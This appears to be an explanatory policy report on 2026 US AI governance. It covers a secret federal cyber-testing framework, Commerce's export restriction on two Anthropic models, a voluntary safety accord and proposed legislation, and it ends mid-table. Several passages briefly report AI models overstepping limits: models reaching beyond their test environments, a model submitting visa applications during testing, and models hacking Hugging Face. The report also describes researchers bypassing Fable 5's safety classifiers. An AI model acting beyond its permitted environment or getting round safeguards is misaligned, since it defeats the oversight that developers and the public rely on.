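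The administration then decided not to publish the framework. Only participating companies will get the details, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also secret, but the order does not classify the framework, which covers matters such as how a company joins. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official who argued that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or what it would measure.

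Smaller AI companies complained, according to Fortune, that much of the industry doesn't know which models are covered, where the threshold is, or which trusted partners get early access. Google can ask the White House what to expect and plan its next release around the answer, but a start-up with thirty employees may not learn that its model is covered until it has already promised customers a release date.

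In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the rules to be published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. These developers have particular reason to want to see the rules, since the order's 30 days are hard to apply to a model that anyone can download on its first day. The AI Now Institute, which is often critical of large AI companies, objects instead that the leaked details do not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

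The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, or weaken a model just enough to stay below a published threshold. The tests might also reveal flaws that attackers could use, or techniques the NSA itself uses. If the government published a list of trusted partners, spies would know where to look for a copy of an unreleased model.

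These reasons don't apply to most of the framework. The White House could publish how to apply, how long a review normally takes, who can see a model, and whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations, without revealing any test questions. This would also help smaller developers decide whether to take part. The White House could keep the partners' names secret and still publish the rules for choosing them.

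As long as the framework stays secret, outsiders have to trust the officials who run it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that deep cuts to federal agencies, contradictory policies and the influence of outside interests had undermined that trust. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen the order and argued that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs without verifiable evidence.

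The White House had not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It does not appear to have released it by early December, or to have named any model that has gone through the review. The government may well have used the framework in private, since the largest developers agreed to it and have released several models since August. But outsiders cannot check how many models the NSA has tested, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

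### How the 2023 and 2026 orders differ

| | The 2023 order | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mainly training compute above 10^26 operations, or a large computing cluster | A classified threshold for cyber abilities |
| Duty | Report on training, security and safety tests | None; developers may offer access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Recipient | Commerce | The federal government, with the NSA director deciding which models count |
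| Sanction | Under the Defense Production Act, up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for willful refusal | None |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force for agencies; voluntary for companies |

Under the framework in Trump's 2026 order, developers can choose to give officials the model itself, so officials can run tests that the developer never thought of or preferred not to run. This provides much better evidence than the answers that Biden's 2023 order could compel from developers. However, a company with something to hide can now decline to take part.

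Declining to take part may be harder than the order suggests. Ropes & Gray called it a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications", and a developer that wants government contracts would be wise to cooperate. The Commerce Department can also restrict a model under export law if officials are worried about it. This pressure works better on companies like Anthropic and Google, which have a lot to lose, than on a small developer that has no federal customers and plans to publish its weights.

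The 2026 order also covers fewer dangers. For dangers outside the NSA's benchmark, such as biological weapons, the government still relies mainly on CAISI's agreements, which no statute requires developers to sign.

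## Why did Commerce restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing of new AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreigners access to two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the restriction 18 days later, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards and promised to work more closely with the government. No court appears to have ruled on whether Commerce had the power to impose the restriction.

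### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone but gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software against hackers. Fable's most important safeguards were "classifiers", smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything harmful.

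Within days, Amazon researchers reported that they had found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company roughly 90 minutes to comply. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, but the letter also covered foreigners inside the country, and an internet address doesn't show a user's citizenship. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus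 4.8, stayed available.

### What the letter required

Bloomberg published the letter four days later, so the main terms are public:

- Anthropic needed a license for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model.
- The requirement included releasing a model to a "foreign person" in the United States, even an Anthropic employee.
- Anthropic could apply for individual licenses through Commerce's usual online system.
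- The requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter.
- Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

Anthropic described the letter as covering every "foreign national", but the export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. An Indian engineer with a green card could therefore have kept working on Fable, while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

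Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, said the reason for it was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not mention Amazon's findings or explain what a foreign intelligence service would do with the models.

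### The administration's account

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a fuller explanation the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the flaw. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's response.

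If this account is right, officials had good reason to worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept Fable's users from the same abilities, and someone had just bypassed one. Officials could not know that evening how much further others would get.

But officials disagreed about when the restriction should end. Sacks thought it depended on Anthropic fixing the flaw. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that second condition by improving its classifier.

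In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he identified CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. Commerce does not appear to have published an assessment of Fable.

### Anthropic's account

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the problem as narrow. The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Nobody had yet found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past safeguards for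 a wide range of harmful tasks.

Anthropic complied, but warned that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and wanted Congress to create a transparent, fair process for doing so, based on technical facts. It argued that Commerce's letter met none of those conditions.

By June 30, Anthropic had tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. It also disclosed that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact missing from its first statement. All eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting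 Anthropic's position.

These tests are strong evidence that Amazon's discovery gave hackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker might have got out of Fable. It is also harder to judge whether Anthropic responded badly to the warning, because neither of its two statements mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model. Its engineers blocked the technique in under three weeks.

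### The earlier fight with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with another part of the administration. It had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

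Some observers therefore suspected that Commerce was punishing Anthropic again, which Just Security reported as speculation. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that from Anthropic's perspective the letter looked like an overreaction at best and part of a vindictive campaign at worst. Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

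On August 27, a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's measures. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The ruling did not cover Commerce's letter, which relied on different laws. Amazon had made a report, and Commerce withdrew the restriction soon after Anthropic dealt with it, which is some evidence against revenge as a simple explanation. The claim that Commerce acted out of hostility remains unproven.

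### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at Commerce the next day. The talks also mattered to foreign governments because their companies and security agencies had lost access to the models. Trump turned down British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that partly restored access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time". He withdrew the remaining restrictions on June 30.

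| Foreign users | From June 12 | From June 26 | From June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff, using Mythos 5 | License needed | No license | No license |
| Staff of approved organizations, using Mythos 5 | License needed | No license | No license |
| Everyone else, using Mythos 5 | License needed | License needed | No license |
| Anyone, using Fable 5 | License needed | License needed | No license |

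For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a license but needed one for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. Commerce may have wanted to wait for the new classifier before restoring public access to Fable 5, but the rule made little sense for Anthropic's staff.

Fable returned on July 1 with a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's tests. The fix therefore probably did little to keep hackers from finding those flaws, but it showed that Anthropic could quickly repair a gap in Fable's safeguards.

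Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement that day was more specific. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to:

- give government testers early access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them
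- quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

The last three promises cover more than new models. Spencer Fane notes that the precise terms of Anthropic's commitments to Commerce are still undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and he did not promise a hearing first.

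### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable runs on a server, so users receive its answers but never a copy of the model. In its letter, Commerce restricted sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners, but did not explain why answering a user's question counts as either.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". An API lets other companies' software use a model. On this reading, Anthropic could have kept serving its customers as long as it kept the weights away from its foreign staff. But Anthropic had 90 minutes to decide and risked criminal penalties if it was wrong, so few lawyers would have recommended relying on that reading. Lutnick's second letter also suggests that he meant to cover ordinary use, because it exempted the foreign employees of approved organizations,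 most of whom presumably never handle the weights.

Commerce's past practice supports Phillips-Robins's position. Since 2009, BIS had not considered remote use of software an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule distinguished potential access to technology from a "release", which must reveal something about the technology itself. Fable's answers reveal very little about its weights or design.

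The government's best reply is probably that a rival could distill Fable by training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of distilling its models. A user who can copy much of a model's ability this way has arguably received some of its technology. The *Review* responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Export rules treat showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, but not handing over the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes far more questions than most customers ask, so it would better justify limits on suspicious accounts than a restriction on everyone.

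Rozenshtein suggests another argument, based on the model's answers instead of the model itself. The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using certain controlled items. If Fable wrote working code for breaking into a bank, that code might qualify, and the user would plainly have received it. The argument would not cover harmless answers, such as a recipe. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter doesn't identify any controlled item that the models help someone develop or use. Commerce would also have to show that Fable's safeguards let through enough dangerous answers to justify restricting all its answers.

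The letter had its strongest legal basis where foreign employees could obtain the model weights themselves. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to weights, but warns that restricting them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Anthropic might also have used a broad definition of release against Commerce. The export rules exempt software that its maker has published. If letting someone use Fable counted as releasing it, Anthropic could have argued that it had already released Fable to the public on June 9. Commerce would have answered that publishing means letting people pass copies on, which Fable's users couldn't do. The argument would not have helped with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

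Sanctions law has two drawbacks here, even though the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. IEEPA, the law behind those sanctions, protects the exchange of informational materials, which arguably include a chatbot's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### Could one letter cover every foreigner?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export rules, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in certain countries will get its product. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power.

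The rule on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under Lutnick's letter, a Canadian accountant needed a license to use Fable for a spreadsheet, although Canada isn't on that list. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

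Commerce could argue that blocking China alone would not work because a Chinese agency might use an account in Canada. But the same argument applies to almost anything on the internet, and accepting it without further evidence would make the list of countries nearly meaningless. A narrower letter could have required Anthropic to block the listed countries and watch for signs that someone was using an account on their behalf.

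Section 4817 is not tied to the same list, so it is a better basis for a worldwide rule, but it imposes procedural duties. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the section requires before identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later told the House committee that Commerce had not carried out an interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one. His answer is more convincing for the first power than for Section 4817. Commerce seems to have combined the first power's speed with Section 4817's reach, and a court might well have required it to meet the conditions of both.

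### What Anthropic could have done

Anthropic could apply for licenses, but Commerce had not published the standards it would use to judge the applications. The four members of Congress asked what those standards were, who would decide and how long decisions would take. Anthropic had a strong incentive to negotiate, because a company whose product is offline cannot wait long for answers.

Anthropic could also have gone to court, though with fewer arguments than it had against the Pentagon. The judge in that case found the supply-chain designation "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which mostly does not apply to export controls. Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a retaliation claim would have needed evidence of motive. The judge in the Pentagon case had plenty of evidence, including officials'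 public attacks on the company, whereas Lutnick's letter contains no such attack. If Anthropic had claimed it was denied fair process, Commerce could have replied that it had to act quickly because a risky model was already in public use, which is a better excuse than the Pentagon had.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. The start-up asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Commerce lifted the restriction a week later, and there does not appear to have been a ruling. Legion would now have to persuade a judge that there is still a dispute to decide, and it would help that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restriction.

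### The government had already tested Fable

In the weeks before Fable's release, US government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government then approved the release. If so, the approval did not stop Commerce from restricting the model three days after it came out.

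Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find some ways around the safeguards, and many more people can try once a model is public, so the testers had not necessarily done a bad job. The bigger problem was that nobody had agreed in advance what kind of failure would justify withdrawing the model. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the old ones, it is hard to see why Commerce needed such drastic action, unless officials had information they haven't disclosed.

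Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same work. Debating these scores would have been more useful to officials and Anthropic than debating whether the flaw was "narrow". But developers would have a reason to underrate jailbreaks of their own models, so someone else should check the scores.

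The case also exposed an awkward division of work inside Commerce. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that CAISI evaluates models but can't restrict them, a power held by BIS, which is not mainly an evaluator. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government also lacks proportionate remedies. For Fable, an obvious one would have been to give Anthropic a few days to block the technique and require a license only if it missed the deadline. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix the flaw, a written deadline would have made the refusal much easier to prove.

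### Has Commerce used the power again?

There is no public sign that Commerce has restricted another model in this way. Is-informed letters are private, so Commerce could have sent others without the public knowing, although a letter that forced a popular model offline would be hard to hide.

The threat may be enough to influence developers. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. No letter ordering OpenAI to do this is known. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

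Relations with Anthropic improved over the summer. Lutnick addressed his June 30 letter to co-founder Tom Brown instead of Amodei, and Brown became more involved in dealing with the White House. In an interview that Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported on September 2, Lutnick said he now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked."

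## What did AI companies promise the White House in September 2026?

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic and five other companies made promises to Trump at the White House in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a two-page agreement that includes a page of signatures. These promises were broader than the ones Anthropic had made to Commerce, which were part of how it got its models back in June. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

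### Four layers of checks

The accord asks each company to do four things, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
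2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of the board of directors receive reports from all these people and make sure the company fixes what they find.

Banks have long used similar layers, because someone under pressure to finish a product is a poor judge of its safety. Suppose the fictional developer Ostrander AI installs software that disconnects a model if it tries to reach the internet during a test. Ostrander's internal team would check that the engineers had left the software on, and the auditor might try to get around it. The board committee would hear from both, so a manager in a hurry could not easily hide a bad result.

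The clause on hacking responds to incidents that summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments. The accord is also broader than the testing under the June 2026 order, which covers only cyber abilities shortly before release.

But the promises are very general. The accord does not appear to define a frontier model, specify how often audits must happen, or set a result that companies must achieve to pass. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before.

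### Who signed

Trump signed the accord with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so Google is the only one of the three largest American cloud companies taking part.

Anthropic's promises apply to its models wherever it trains them, including on computing power it rents from Amazon. The absence of Amazon and Microsoft therefore leaves a gap only for the models they develop themselves and those of cloud customers that have not signed. The accord has no provision for cloud companies to identify their customers or report large training runs, so Google has not promised to do either.

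### The Super Intelligence Force

At the White House, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). On October 4, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

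Clayton chairs the task force, and its three vice chairs are Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Michael joined the administration in 2025 to run the Pentagon's research, and Kupor joined the same year to run the federal personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The task force had adopted a charter by October 15, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

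A President can set up a task force by announcing one, but only Congress can give it the power to fine companies or force them to hand over documents. The Super Intelligence Force does not appear to have any such power. In its first action, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) traces this action to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

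Biden's 2023 order also required reports, but it relied on the Defense Production Act, under which someone who willfully refused could go to prison. There is no known comparable penalty for ignoring the task force.

Its members do have powers in their other jobs. The most relevant are Ferguson's, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy promises. The accord states that its four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. If Ostrander signed it, advertised independent audits and never hired an auditor, the FTC would have a plausible case. The case would be much weaker against a company that hired an undemanding auditor, since the accord doesn't specify what a good audit is.

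### The deadlines of December 3

The accord had no deadlines. On December 3, the task force met the six companies and agreed on some, and the White House published them that evening. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report, which described them as "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". The table combines the accounts in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

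| Deadline | Each company's commitment | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for its internal controls | Agreed |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

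Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check. The board committee could meet on the day the standards are due, before the auditor has tested anything. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline by the end of January without a completed audit.

It is also unclear whether the "minimum internal standards" will be the same for all six companies. If each company writes its own, a company with easy standards could get a better report than one with demanding standards.

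### Where an audit finding goes

Suppose Ostrander signs the accord, and its auditor finds that the software for disconnecting models fails about one time in twenty. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure Ostrander fixes it. The accord does not provide for reporting the finding to anyone beyond the committee.

| Possible recipient | Does the accord send the finding there? | How it might get there anyway |
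|---|---|---|
| The board committee | Yes | |
| The Super Intelligence Force | No | Ostrander volunteers it, or the fault causes an incident that Ostrander reports |
| The government's model testers | No | They find the same fault during voluntary tests |
| Other AI companies | No | Ostrander raises it at one of their regular meetings on standards |
| Customers and the public | No | Ostrander publishes it, or an employee leaks it |

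The task force's request for incident reports doesn't fill this gap, since it covers only what a model has already done, and an audit is most useful when it finds a weakness before anything has happened. Anthropic's June promises to Commerce come closer because they include telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, but they apply only to Anthropic.

Companies sometimes share sensitive discoveries with the government. At the December meeting, they and the task force discussed weaknesses that AI companies had recently found in cryptography. Both repeated the government's view that these were not "an immediate and widespread threat". But a company has less reason to tell officials about flaws in its own security.

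Keeping some findings private is sensible. If Ostrander published the exact way to get past its safeguards, criminals could use it before engineers fixed the flaw. That risk would justify a delay or a summary without the technical details, but it doesn't explain why the government should be told nothing.

Much therefore depends on the board committee. Its members may be independent in the usual sense that they don't work for the company, but still owe their seats to the chief executive. Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and controls most of its shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who insisted on delaying a model. A committee that reports to no one outside the company would have little leverage against him.

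### Choosing and paying the auditor

Under the accord, each company is to "partner with" an auditor, and the White House statement uses the word "hire". The company therefore chooses its auditor and presumably pays it, although the accord doesn't cover payment. This gives auditors who want to be rehired the next year a reason to be lenient.

Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they examine also pay them. But American law restricts the other services an auditor can sell to a public company it audits, and a separate board inspects auditors' work. Accountants also have detailed rules on what a company's books should contain. AI auditors working under the accord have no such restrictions, inspections or rules. They could also lack access to the model, the engineers or the records of past failures, because the accord doesn't specify what a company must let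 them see.

Patrick Sullivan, who works for the audit firm A-LIGN, asked for such rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argued that a credible audit market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being "undercut by those who don't." Sullivan has a commercial interest in this, since rules would probably bring firms like his more business, but the problem is real. If a three-month examination and a two-week one both count, Ostrander will be tempted to choose the cheaper one.

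### Missing a deadline

Duball noted in September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. The December deadlines did not add any. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by December 31 will face no fine, and the accord doesn't provide for suspending or expelling it.

The most likely consequence is embarrassment, and only if someone notices. Companies have agreed to announce only the plan for internal controls. The White House could ask the six companies for their auditors' names on January 1 and publish a list, which would take very little effort.

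Officials could also press a company by withholding government contracts or restricting a model, as Commerce did with Fable. But export controls would be poorly suited to punishing a company for failing to hold a board meeting. Officials could also make such threats for any reason, so companies would learn little from them about what they have to do.

### Is a voluntary accord better than nothing?

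The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies meet the first deadlines, all six will have auditors about three months after signing, whereas the 2021 cloud order has not produced a binding rule in nearly six years. Companies can also revise their controls as models change, without waiting for an agency to collect comments. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations shows how quickly a fixed rule can go out of date.

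Supporters also see the accord as a basis for later law. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Zuckerberg told reporters, "this is a start". A year of audits would help Congress learn their cost and their findings, provided the companies share the results. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap, because Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. However, companies might cite the accord as proof that no law is necessary.

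Critics mainly object to relying on the companies to police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans that September, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

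OpenAI's recent history supports both sides. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security for months before its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it, but a board committee that heard from such a team directly, as the accord proposes, might have acted on the warnings.

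The companies' relations with the White House also raise doubt about enforcement. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, The Straits Times reports. The donation doesn't show that Trump will treat OpenAI leniently, but fixed penalties would give people less reason to suspect that he will.

### How companies kept their promises of 2023

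The Biden White House obtained similar promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, protect unreleased model weights and publish reports on what their models could do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, only xAI had not made the earlier promises.

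*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the study could count only what companies disclosed, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in public. But two years after the promise, outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies had kept it. Compliance with the 2026 accord will probably be even harder to judge, because the accord doesn't include anything like the 2023 promise to publish reports on models. The outside audits could make up for this if each company published the auditor's name, what the auditor was allowed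 to examine, and a short summary of the result.

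## Should reporting be required by law?

As of December 2026, no federal law requires AI developers to report regularly on their models or to tell the government when a model breaks into someone else's computer. The September accord relies on promises, and companies can decline the testing described in the June 2026 order. Members of Congress have proposed replacements ranging from incident reports to a ban on some kinds of AI.

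### Voluntary, compulsory or forbidden

The Trump administration's first argument for voluntary measures is competition with China. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes the White House's AI plan of July 2025, which called for the country to "innovate faster and more comprehensively than our competitors" and to remove unnecessary regulatory barriers. In the June 2026 order, Trump promised to "work closely with industry" to bring the best and most secure technology into use quickly. His officials had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

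Voluntary review may encourage cooperation, since an engineer may speak more freely to a government tester than to an inspector who can fine the company. But the Congressional Research Service lists three ways it could miss a dangerous model: a major developer declines to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want Congress to require reports by law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos persuaded her to join him. A statute would cover companies that prefer not to report voluntarily. Unlike Biden's 2023 order, it would also survive a change of president, although a hostile administration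 could still leave the responsible office without staff.

Others want compulsory testing. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, supported Trump's order but told Roll Call, "I would go farther." He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would make reviews mandatory. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, two groups concerned about AI's risks, also asked Congress to make the order's reviews compulsory.

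Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover systems people already use.

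### What each bill would require

The table includes the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from part of their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Draft Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Sanders-Casar bill |
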